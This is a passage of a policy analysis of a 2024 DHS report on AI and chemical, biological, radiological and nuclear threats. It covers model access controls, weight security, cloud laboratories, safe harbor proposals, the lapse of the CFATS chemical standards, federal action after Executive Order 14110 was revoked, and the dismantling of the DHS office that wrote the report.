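A technical advance may make it cheaper to give different users different abilities. The most thorough way is to train a separate model for each group, but few developers could afford that. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead trained one model with several removable modules, each of which absorbs the knowledge of one sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Removing a module removes most of that knowledge and leaves a model much like one trained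 on filtered data. For five sets of abilities, this cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models. A developer could release the version without the virology module to everyone and keep the complete one for approved scientists.

Companies have also started to restrict general-purpose models, although not always because of CBRN weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* that Anthropic had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic made that decision itself, and the DHS proposal would also have left such decisions to developers.

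### Guarding weights and checking customers

Restricting a model's release offers little protection if someone can steal its weights. The weights are files, and a thief who copies them avoids both the cost of training and the developer's controls on users. MeriTalk reported that DHS recommended guardrails against the "reverse engineering, loss, or leakage of sensitive AI model weights" by states or others. These could include training in cybersecurity and insider threats, and investment in programs to detect those threats.

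The leading companies had promised much of this in 2023 for their unreleased models, but the DHS wording also covered accidental leaks and attempts to work out a model's contents from outside. The suggested measures look modest for the job. Staff training may stop a careless employee, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee or break in through a supplier. Stopping it requires expensive changes to how a company stores and handles its weights, and a university group could hardly afford them.

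DHS also had to identify which model weights were "sensitive". Securing weights only matters if the developer has decided not to publish them, and the coverage mentions no test for making that decision.

DHS wanted stricter controls on access to biological design and retrosynthesis tools, including Know Your Customer checks. A retrosynthesis provider, for example, might confirm a customer's identity and employer, ask about the intended work, and keep a record of searches. It would look more closely at any request that did not fit the customer's stated business. MeriTalk reported that developers could draw on "Secure by Design", a federal cybersecurity initiative that encourages software makers to build in security from the start instead of leaving it to customers.

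These checks are most useful against outsiders with no scientific position. They would do much less to stop a trained chemist with a real job, who is also best able to use the tool, so the records may be more useful than the initial check. Strict checks could also push customers toward a less careful competitor or a free downloadable tool, unless the whole industry adopted the same checks.

AI agents make it harder to verify who is using a design tool, a problem that was easier to overlook in 2024. When an agent operates the tool for someone, the tool's provider may know only which company runs the agent. For the check to work, that company would have to verify its own users and give the provider enough information to trace a suspicious request to a person.

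### Whether the report was about open models

Callahan had said that open models were not the report's focus and that the data inside a model mattered more. She told FedScoop that understanding some of the weights of open-source AI might be helpful but could also reveal more information. Axios, however, placed the report at the center of the debate over access to AI models. It wrote that national security officials who warned about open models were echoing the report's argument that such models would make it easier to engineer pathogens.

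The passages quoted elsewhere fit Callahan's account better. In them, DHS warned about "publicly available" tools and widespread access to advanced AI. That includes ChatGPT, which anyone can use although OpenAI has not released its weights. Publicly available tools are not always open, so an argument about them isn't necessarily about open models.

Axios was still right that the report mattered to that debate. If developers had followed the advice on granular release, those who normally publish everything would have had to change the most, because a company with a closed model already controls its weights and knows its customers. A reader could therefore see the recommendations as favoring closed models, even if CWMD did not intend that.

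Callahan's emphasis on data could help developers of open models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if governments control the most dangerous data well enough, releasing models openly is less worrying, because people who download them will find it harder to add the missing abilities. This depends on the data not already being public, which is true of data from some future experiments but not of most existing sequences.

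*Public Safety*, a study of open models by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), found it unclear how the CBRN risk from modifying an open model compared with the risk from tricking a future closed model into answering. It recommended that researchers study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, since the answer might differ among them.

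## Recommendations for laboratories, suppliers and federal agencies

DHS also advised the laboratories that could turn a dangerous design into a real material, their suppliers and the agencies that oversee both. Unlike safeguards inside a model, controls at this stage work the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a downloaded tool or a textbook.

### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers direct remotely. According to Nextgov, DHS warned that attackers might use one to develop weapon components, possibly anonymously, and wanted more oversight of who gets access.

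*Cloud labs and other new actors in the biotechnology ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how customers use a cloud lab. A customer opens an account by giving personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and a means of payment, then plans an experiment in the provider's software, which turns the plan into instructions for robots. The materials can come from the customer or the provider's stock. While the robots work, the customer can usually watch the data arrive and adjust the experiment. At the end, the customer downloads the results, and the provider sometimes ships back physical products.

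Such a service could replace some of the equipment and manual skill an attacker lacks, but Brockmann and colleagues expect it to help mainly with development and testing. An attacker might hide a small amount of a toxic agent among other products, but the provider would probably notice production of a military quantity. The customer also needs enough laboratory experience to set a sensible goal and foresee problems. This suggests that a beginner would gain less than a small state weapons program, which has some trained scientists and could pose as a university.

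Customers who must give a name and pay seem unlikely to remain fully anonymous, so a false identity is the more realistic danger. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably verify a customer's affiliation, and they expect customer checks to hinder terrorist groups more than states. Providers can watch for known pathogens and controlled chemicals but have few warning signs when someone is developing a new agent. But an automated laboratory records every instruction and result, so an attacker would leave much more evidence there than at a private bench.

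Some providers already have security checks. *Safe-SDL* (2026) notes that Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial provider, authenticates its users and checks their commands against a set of authorized experiments. These checks establish who has logged in and whether the experiment is permitted, but not why the customer wants it.

Export controls are poorly suited to cloud laboratories. A foreign customer who uses the provider's materials and wants only data may never ship anything across a border. Officials then have to decide whether the instructions or the results count as controlled technology, and many results would qualify for an exemption for basic research. Governments also disagree about whether a company exports software when a foreign customer runs it on the company's servers. These difficulties are a problem for DHS, which was counting on export controls as one of the existing laws that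 could help.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated research, points to another approach, in which providers would screen customers and form a security consortium like the one gene synthesis companies use to regulate themselves. The industry seems small enough for this, since a few companies can agree on rules more easily than hundreds can. A RAND survey from April 2025, listed in RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management*, covered 15 cloud laboratories worldwide. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs.

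AI is also making automated laboratories easier to direct. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still had to prepare the reagents, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, so they don't show that a beginner could do dangerous work. But the person making the request no longer has to supply the expertise, because the people who built and maintain the laboratory already have.

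### A responsible official in each laboratory

DHS suggested that biological laboratories consider appointing an official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", FedScoop reported. This border between computer work and laboratory work had worried Callahan. The official might review designs before anyone orders DNA or books machine time, and a supplier with doubts about an order would know whom to call.

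Checks inside the laboratory make most sense where the laboratory can make its own DNA. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, benchtop DNA synthesizers bypass the screening that DNA companies do, so an internal check may be the only one. The review recommends that laboratories require human authorization at safety-critical stages and keep logs that nobody can alter. It describes existing controls on laboratories run by AI agents as weak.

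The official would need enough independence to stop a colleague's experiment. In a small company, the job could easily go to the scientist whose work most needs checking. The proposal also does nothing about laboratories that avoid oversight. After unauthorized biological laboratories were discovered in Las Vegas and in Reedley, California, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that American policymakers seemed to have little idea how many more there were.

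### Safe harbor for people who report problems

A safe harbor protects people from penalties when they report a hazard or their own mistake. Callahan told Nover about two parts of the proposal. The first was for people who work in laboratories or sell to them to make a habit of reporting anything odd, which she summed up as "if you see something, say something". The second would protect anyone who made a report from civil or criminal prosecution, including someone who had accidentally created a new threat. She said that protection "may need regulation".

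A university or company could start on the first part immediately by setting up a telephone number and promising not to punish staff who call it. The second part is harder because CWMD could not make promises on behalf of prosecutors. A scientist who reported an accident to DHS would still have to fear federal or state prosecution and private lawsuits. The people the government most needs to hear from, those who have made the most serious mistakes, may therefore have the strongest reason to keep quiet, and reassuring them would probably take a law.

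Congress set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2015, when it passed a law that protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A stopgap measure keeps the protection in place only until December 11, 2026. The lobbying suggests that companies value the protection, but the short extension shows that its future can become uncertain. A laboratory deciding whether to report an accident would want to know that any protection it was promised would still exist when prosecutors read the report.

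Congress would also have to decide whom to protect. If immunity covered everyone, a reckless researcher could escape punishment by filing a report just before getting caught. A law could instead cover prompt, honest reports of accidents and exclude deliberate or grossly careless work. Some people would still be unsure whether they were covered, so they would need a way to get legal advice before giving their names.

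### Gaps in the law

DHS wrote that the country had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development, according to FedScoop. Many agencies each handled part of the work, which made it harder to share information and regulate.

Callahan told the Washington AI Network that export controls, trade law, technology transfer rules, privacy law, cybersecurity law and foreign investment review could all apply to parts of the problem. She thought this let the government approach a threat from several directions but left it without a "unified front".

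Suppose an American company's AI model designs a new toxin for a customer abroad, who then pays a cloud laboratory to test it. The Commerce Department might look into the export, the FBI into the customer, and health officials into the toxin. But none of them would necessarily ask whether the company had tested its model properly before releasing it.

The "known limitations" that DHS saw in chemical and biological rules would exist even without chatbots. When Nover asked Callahan about gaps in the law, she said existing laws gave her plenty to work with, but she would like to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) back.

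### The chemical facility standards

DHS set up CFATS in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them at the facilities that held them. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the program. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how the program worked. About 45,000 American facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. CISA classed some 3,200 of them as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of chemicals they held.

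Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fencing, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and CISA could order a facility to correct any failings. CISA also required facilities to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of their staff, and of unescorted visitors to sensitive areas. Facilities relied on CISA to check for terrorist ties because companies can't search the government's watchlist themselves.

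The CFATS program ended on July 28, 2023, three months before Biden signed his AI order. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul argued that the program burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. The duplication complaint had some basis, since GAO had compared CFATS with eight other federal chemical security programs in 2021 and found overlapping requirements in six. However, GAO also found facilities that CFATS might wrongly have left out.

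CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the watchlist when the program lapsed. Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress* reported that the agency had been receiving about 9,000 names a month and had found more than ten people with terrorist ties in all. That is few for so many checks, but the checks cost only about $500,000 a year, and a single insider at a large chemical plant could kill many people. The inspections probably mattered more. About a third of them had revealed security gaps, so CISA estimated within months of the lapse that it had already missed hundreds of gaps.

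Congress had not revived the standards when GAO reported in September 2026. Facilities now decide on their own security and can ask for help from ChemLock, a free, voluntary CISA program. But CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025, and the agency cut back its on-site assessments. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their staff checked. CISA rejected the recommendation, even though its own officials had told GAO that the lack of checks posed significant risks.

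CFATS had no connection with AI, but it made chemicals harder to steal from large plants, and someone with a recipe from a chatbot still needs the ingredients. It would have done much less to stop someone from buying small quantities, because it applied to facilities with large stocks. Bringing it back would close only part of the gap that worried DHS.

The lapse also exposed a limit of voluntary security, because a company can pay for its own fence but can't search the terrorist watchlist without the government's help. The Congressional Research Service observed that regulation may encourage companies to join voluntary programs, especially when those programs make the rules cheaper to follow. Offshore oil and gas companies, for example, have strict security rules and cooperate more with the government voluntarily than some less regulated parts of the industry do. If AI companies behave the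 same way, delaying regulation could weaken the voluntary standards in the meantime.

### Why DHS did not ask for new powers

Although Biden had invited proposals for regulation, Callahan told the Washington AI Network that the government should first give developers expert advice and common standards, then see how far it could enforce safety under existing law. She said it should go to Congress or change its regulations only after finding gaps.

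There were good reasons for this order. Mayorkas thought regulation too slow for new threats, and in 2024 there was no agreed way to test a model for chemical or biological risks. A law that fixed the details then might have required the wrong tests for years. Another reason, which Callahan did not give, is that the government could issue guidance at once, whereas Congress had just let a chemical security program expire despite almost unanimous support in the House.

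The main objection is that companies can ignore voluntary standards, as Callahan's own example of the online advertising code illustrates. Companies adopted that code to avoid legislation, promising to tell people how they targeted advertisements and to let them opt out. DHS proposed to write clearer standards for AI developers, but without enforcement, a developer could still ignore them if it found them too expensive.

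DHS was relying on existing law to deal with such a company, but most of the laws Callahan listed serve other purposes. Criminal law can punish an attacker, but a developer that tested its model carelessly may have committed no crime. Export controls may limit who can receive a company's technology without requiring the company to find out what the technology can do. Intellectual property law, which Callahan also mentioned to Nover, mostly protects a model's owners from people who copy it.

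Regulators can also require companies to test their models without writing every test into law, so the technical details can change while the duty remains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, try to break their safeguards and report incidents.

The history of gene synthesis screening gives more support to the DHS approach. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how the screening of DNA orders in the United States began as a voluntary practice and later drew action by presidents and Congress. Companies have supported legal requirements for screening, perhaps because those that already pay for it want their competitors to pay too. AI companies that test carefully might come to support testing requirements for the same reason.

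Starting with voluntary standards was therefore reasonable in 2024. The plan's weakness was that Callahan gave no deadline for deciding whether new laws were necessary and did not say what would count as failure. Her experience with the advertising companies suggests that failure could be hard to spot.

### Coordination among agencies

Because there was no new law and no single agency in charge, much depended on existing agencies working together. FedScoop reported that DHS recommended adding the CBRN risks of AI to plans these agencies already had to follow. One was the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy, which assigns work on natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats. The others were three of Biden's national security memorandums: number 15 on biological threats and pandemics, number 16 on the security of food and agriculture, and number 19 on terrorism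 involving weapons of mass destruction.

This was practical, since agencies pay more attention to a task in a plan they must report on than to advice in a separate document. The memorandums also brought in agriculture officials, who might otherwise have ignored a report about AI and weapons even though an attacker could target crops or livestock. But a president can change such memorandums without asking Congress, so a later one could drop the tasks Biden added.

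DHS also wanted common guidance on when information about AI and CBRN threats should be classified. Without it, one agency might classify a dangerous answer it got from a model while another agency shared the same answer with the model's developer. Too much secrecy would keep developers from fixing their models, because many of their staff have no security clearance, but sharing results too freely could give attackers a list of questions that produce dangerous answers. The decision is especially difficult when each fact in an answer is public and only the combination is dangerous.

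DHS recommended including AI in the threat information that federal agencies regularly share with state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to MeriTalk. It also called for a designated federal body to teach policymakers, scientists and the public what AI can do and what risks it brings.

Warnings help only if the people who receive them know what to do next. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, notes that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. A bulletin about AI-designed pathogens would be of little use to an agent holding an unlabeled vial unless the agent also knew which laboratory could test it and how quickly.

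### AI for detection, attribution and treatment

Biden had also asked how AI could help counter CBRN threats. Axios reported that DHS wanted tools to trace chemical and biological attacks to their source, check whether countries were keeping to weapons agreements, and recognize patterns that might reveal an attack before it happened.

DHS had the most experience with detection. Callahan told Nover that CWMD was already using AI to refine the algorithms that identify CBRN materials, and to search written content for signs of a biological threat. One likely benefit is fewer false alarms. If a port scans a million harmless containers and wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have 10,000 to open. Reducing the rate to 0.1% leaves 1,000, which inspectors can examine more carefully. But real attacks are very rare, so developers have few examples with which to check that a system with fewer false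 alarms isn't also missing more threats.

Attribution is harder. Investigators can compare a pathogen's DNA, or the impurities in a chemical, with samples from known sources, and AI might find similarities they would miss. But countries that might be hiding a weapons program are the least likely to provide samples. A mistake could also lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country, so officials would need to know how often the tool is wrong and be able to check its reasoning against other evidence.

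DHS also urged federal agencies and companies to use AI to design and test protective equipment, vaccines and synthetic antibodies, according to CDO Magazine. The technology has advanced considerably since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, as Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported. Because such abilities could also help attackers, Anthropic does not make them generally available in its most capable model. Scientists working on treatments will need a quick way to get approval to use them, particularly during an outbreak.

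Governments have begun to fund these uses. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). AI may shorten the search for a vaccine or an antibody, but people still have to test it for safety and manufacture it in large quantities. An attacker doesn't need safety trials and may need only a small amount of a contagious pathogen. Faster drug design will therefore help most against biological threats if detection also improves, because an earlier warning gives scientists more time for testing and manufacturing, which AI can't yet speed up much.

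## What was carried out before and after the order was revoked

Between April 2024 and January 2025, federal agencies worked on several of the problems DHS had raised, especially the testing of language models. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110 and cut the White House's biosecurity staff. In spring 2026, Congress broke up CWMD, the office that wrote the report. By August 2026, the Trump administration was rebuilding some of what it had cut. Several of the report's ideas survived, mostly because other people had proposed them too.

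It is hard to firmly attribute any government action to the DHS report. An action counts as caused by the report only if an official document or someone involved cites the report as a reason for it. If an action matches a recommendation but has another known source, it is only consistent with the report. If nobody has explained why an agency acted, the origin is unknown.

### The nine months before the revocation

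Callahan had mentioned an implementation plan for the recommendations, but no public version is known. After leaving the government, she defended CWMD in an op-ed in The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She wrote that the office had studied how AI could eventually lower the barriers to weapons "once thought too complex for non-state actors", but did not mention a plan or any recommendation that an agency or company had adopted. This is weak evidence that no plan was finished, since the op-ed was short and a plan could have stayed inside the government. But Callahan was listing her office's achievements to save it, so she had reason to mention a finished plan.

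The AI Safety Institute did the most visible work. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published results from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biological capabilities, cyberattacks and software development. This government testing went further than DHS had proposed, since Callahan wanted companies to test their own models with the government's help. It also had a separate origin, because Biden's order requiring the DHS report had also directed NIST, the institute's parent agency, to work on testing.

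Tests of chatbots reveal little about design tools, which DHS had treated as a separate danger. In October 2024 the institute asked the public how developers of AI models for chemistry and biology, including protein design tools, could assess those models and reduce the risk of misuse. It took comments until early December, and the roughly seven weeks left before the change of president were not enough to turn the answers into guidance.

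The institute got further with general-purpose models. In mid-January 2025 it published a second draft of its advice on managing their misuse, with an appendix on chemical and biological risks. This was probably the closest the government came to the common standards Callahan had wanted, but it was still a draft when Trump took office a few days later.

DHS had also wanted its new AI Safety and Security Board to spread good practice. In November 2024 the department published a framework it had developed with the board. Its recommendations included that AI developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. But the framework was about critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, so at best it only partly addressed the report's concerns about weapons. In January 2025 the department's new leadership ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the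 board's.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's most detailed instructions on chemical and biological testing came six months after DHS submitted its report, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He signed it on October 24, 2024, and gave the agencies these tasks, among others:

- By April 22, 2025, the AI Safety Institute would seek to test at least two advanced models before release, including for their ability to speed up work on chemical or biological weapons.
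- By the same date, it would issue guidance for developers on how to measure such abilities, reduce misuse and check whether their safeguards worked.
- Also by April 22, the National Science Foundation would try to bring universities and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing risky biological and chemical models and data.
- By May 22, the Energy Department, DHS and the institute would write a roadmap for classified tests.
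- By June 21, agencies that were building AI systems on biological and chemical data would support work on better defenses, including ways to screen orders sent to cloud laboratories.
- By July 21, the Energy Department would start a pilot project with facilities able to run classified tests.
- By April 17, 2026, White House offices would write guidance on biological and chemical research done entirely on computers.

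Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum, before any of these deadlines. By then the institute had probably completed part of the first task by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although it had started on the Claude model before the memorandum was signed. There is no public account of whether the agencies finished the rest. Classified testing would leave little public trace, so the lack of an account does not prove that they stopped.

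The memorandum required the roadmap to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons, a problem that the coverage of the DHS report does not mention. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing such weapons, and a foreign government might not believe that an American team getting designs from an AI model was only checking the model's safety.

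Biden also set earlier deadlines for nuclear risks than for chemical and biological ones. He gave the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, 120 days to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and told the department to complete initial evaluations within 180 days. For chemical and biological risks, the agencies had 210 days just to plan classified testing. DHS had concentrated on chemistry and biology, but the government was better prepared to test for nuclear and radiological risks. This was probably because the NNSA already had the specialists, the secure facilities and control of the secret data, while knowledge of chemical and biological weapons was spread across many agencies.

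Several tasks resemble the DHS recommendations, particularly the ones on cloud laboratories and publishing standards. Biden described the publishing task as furthering the activities in two parts of his 2023 order, including section 4.4, where he had asked for the DHS report. This is the closest thing to documentary evidence of a link to the report, but it is weak because section 4.4 also covered the National Academies' study and the screening of DNA orders, and Biden could have meant either.

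### What the revocation changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, in an order that rescinded dozens of Biden's actions. This had little direct effect on the DHS report, because revocation only ended the duties the order imposed, and DHS had finished the report nine months earlier. The report was never legally binding, so companies could still choose whether to follow its advice on training data.

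The revocation's indirect effects were larger. Biden's White House had been checking agencies' progress on the order's tasks and announcing the results, which gave officials a reason to keep working on related proposals. Revoking the order ended that pressure and removed the basis for its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Those reports might have supplied the comparable results that CWMD lacked. Three days later Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of strengthening America's lead in AI. A finished report could not be suspended, but an official who wanted to act on one now had to show that it fitted the new policy.

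Biden had written the October memorandum to fulfill another section of the same order, but a memorandum signed by a president does not lapse automatically when a successor revokes the order that called for it. Trump did not name the memorandum in the revocation, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums within 45 days and recommend which to rescind. The review also covered the three older memorandums to which DHS had wanted to add the CBRN risks of AI, so it became uncertain whether agencies would have to keep following them.

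### Federal policy since January 2025

At the end of Biden's term, about 30 people worked on a White House biosecurity team that coordinated federal agencies and advised senior officials, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, an August 2026 summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. It also closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and a health security unit in the National Security Council. Biden's memorandum had assigned the pandemic office to help write the guidance on computer-based research, but the office was gone more than a year before the deadline.

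The new administration continued to work on these risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it would test for. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, directed the center to evaluate advanced models for national security risks with help from agencies that had CBRN expertise. It also called for suppliers of synthetic DNA to verify their customers and share information that could expose malicious ones. DHS had made similar recommendations on expert testing and customer checks, but it wanted the checks to cover AI design tools as well as DNA.

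The plan recommended federal investment in cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely, because they could speed up science. DHS, by contrast, had wanted more oversight of who could use them. The two aims are compatible, and a government that pays for such laboratories is well placed to set conditions on access. But if the government invests before it sets those conditions, the gap DHS described will widen.

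#### DNA screening

The policy that advanced furthest concerns companies that make DNA to order. In 2024 the Biden administration adopted a framework that used federal research money to encourage screening. In a May 2025 order on the safety of biological research, Trump asked for a revised version within 90 days, or by early August. More than a year after that deadline, *The Washington Post* reported that no replacement had appeared.

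The United States has since adopted a new DNA screening policy for federal grantees. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called the new system workable for federally funded science but noted that only Congress could cover everyone else. The policy would cover a university laboratory with a federal grant, but might not cover a private company spending its investors' money or a person paying by credit card. Many suppliers screen all their orders anyway, but an attacker can look for one that does not.

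According to Hopkins, this policy has kept moving under presidents of both parties because Democrats and Republicans both see DNA screening as a matter of national security, many companies want a legal requirement, and biosecurity incidents have kept attention on the subject. The remaining obstacles include deadlock in Congress, limits on what federal agencies can regulate, and the risk that the industry will write rules to suit itself. Hopkins also expects American rules to have effects abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. Hopkins wants Congress to build on NIST, which still has a program on the subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.

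DHS deserves little credit for this, because DNA screening had older and separate origins. The history still helps in judging the report, because none of the conditions Hopkins describes applied to most of its recommendations. No established industry was asking Congress to require safe harbors or checks on users of design tools.

#### Rebuilding in 2026

By August 2026 the administration was restoring some of its biosecurity work. It had reopened the pandemic office that spring, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological risks, and was offering the government a special version of its model for biodefense. A White House official told *The Washington Post* that the administration had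 been developing policy for more than a year and called Biden's approach limited, but did not answer questions about the staff cuts. The former officials the newspaper interviewed thought the rebuilding was not enough.

None of these accounts mentions the DHS report. They attribute the renewed interest to the outbreak and to the companies' warnings that their models were becoming more capable in biology. These warnings have the same weakness as the evidence CWMD collected in 2024, because they come from the firms that sell the models. The government can now check some of the warnings through its testing center, but only with the companies' cooperation.

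In a speech to the United Nations in September 2025, Trump also proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal inspection system. The proposal closely matches one of the report's ideas for using AI defensively, which was to check whether countries keep to weapons agreements. But specialists had been discussing how to verify the treaty for decades, and Trump did not say where the idea came from.

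### Where each recommendation stands

The table covers the main proposals. "None known" means that no public action has come to light, which is not proof that nothing happened.

| DHS proposal | Action by January 20, 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Link to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sensitive data out of AI training | Biden asked for standards on publishing risky data and models | Developers still lacked expert-backed guidance in February 2026 | Consistent |
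| Write standard questions and danger thresholds for language models | AI Safety Institute drafted guidance on measuring misuse risks | No common federal threshold known | Consistent |
| Use outside testers before release | The institute tested two models by agreement with their developers | Federal testing continues but is voluntary | Consistent |
| Limit access to design tools and check their users | The institute asked for public comment | No federal requirement known | Unknown |
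| Oversee access to cloud laboratories | Biden told agencies to support screening of orders | No result known | Unknown |
| Have an official in each laboratory watch the step from design to production | None known | None known | None |
| Protect people who report hazards | None known | None known | None |
| Spread good practice through the DHS AI board | DHS published a framework on critical infrastructure | DHS ended the board's memberships in January 2025 | Consistent |
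| Add AI to existing plans on biodefense and terrorism | None known | Trump ordered a review of the memorandums involved | None |
| Include AI in threat information | DHS said CWMD would add AI to its regular risk assessments | The assessments moved to another office | Probably caused, if DHS did it |
| Use AI for detection and treatment | CWMD was already using AI for detection | DHS plans large investments in detecting biological threats | Consistent |

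The most likely direct result of the report is a promise from DHS, which wrote it. A DHS spokesperson made the promise to Nextgov for an article about the report, so the connection is reasonably clear, but there is no public evidence that CWMD kept the promise.

An agency was already working on most of the proposals that advanced. The AI Safety Institute, for example, was going to test models whether or not DHS recommended it. No agency was working on safe harbor. The suggestion that laboratories have a responsible official depended on thousands of them acting individually, and some may have done so without outsiders knowing.

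Much of the subject was still unresolved two years after DHS published its report. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues made separate recommendations on biological data, biological AI tools and the regulation of laboratories, and devoted about 15 pages to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

### The end of CWMD

CWMD had nearly closed while it was working on the report. In the op-ed, Callahan noted that the House had voted unanimously in 2023 to renew the office. Congress as a whole, however, passed only temporary extensions.

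Callahan wrote the op-ed after reports that the office might close, with the 2026 World Cup less than 18 months away. She argued for keeping the office open mainly by citing the connections CWMD had built. In Seattle, she wrote, committees overseeing its air-monitoring program were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that group went on to detect the country's first COVID-19 case. For the Indianapolis 500 motor race, the office had helped bring in trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida. Although Callahan had presented the AI report as proof of the office's value, she gave AI only one sentence in the op-ed.

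The Trump administration put its plan into the budget for fiscal 2026. The detailed request came out on May 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request* (2025). Since fiscal 2007, Congress had barred DHS from spending money on most reorganizations without explicit permission. Congress made an exception in fiscal 2022 to let DHS move certain functions out of CWMD. The administration now wanted an exception that would allow what the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) calls the office's "complete dismantling".

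Congress agreed in *Public Law 119–86*, which Trump signed on April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. Section 513 allowed the department to move all of CWMD's functions, including those of its assistant secretary, as long as it followed a table in an explanatory statement. Congress gave that statement the same effect as the formal explanation that normally accompanies a spending law. Congress gave CWMD no money of its own but did not repeal the section of the U.S. Code that created the office. In May 2026, Chemical Facility Security News argued that Congress needed to rewrite that section to match what it had done.

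#### Where the money went

The statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divides the office's work among seven parts of DHS.

| Recipient | Main functions received | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment, planning of detection systems, and the National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57.2 million |
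| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation scanners at ports and borders, and portable detectors | $42.1 million |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | Portable and handheld detectors | $4.6 million |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Training and exercises, aid to cities, and biological support | $216.7 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics and development of detectors | $54.4 million |

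FEMA received well over half of the money. The total is about $375 million, about 8% less than the $409 million for CWMD in fiscal 2025. Congress kept spending on equipment the same but cut research and development by about 18% and operations and support, which pays for staff, by about 11%. Those two cuts matter more here than their size suggests, because a study of a new danger such as AI would depend on research and staff.

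The closure saved less than $35 million. In July 2025 Congress had given DHS about $191 billion extra, mostly for immigration enforcement, border security and the Coast Guard, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the closure very well. Chemical Facility Security News said it made sense for border officers to run the radiation scanners they already used, and for FEMA, which does much of the department's training, to take over CWMD's training. But no single office is now responsible for the whole subject.

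Congress tried to address this by telling the Secretary to appoint one senior official to coordinate work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats across the department. The Secretary also had 90 days, until July 29, 2026, to explain to the appropriations committees how DHS would avoid weakening CWMD's functions. The coordinator is a career-level executive, whereas CWMD was run by an assistant secretary with her own staff and budget. Chemical Facility Security News expected the change to reduce the influence of this work within the department. That seems likely, because a coordinator has to persuade FEMA or the border agency to spend money that CWMD could once spend directly.

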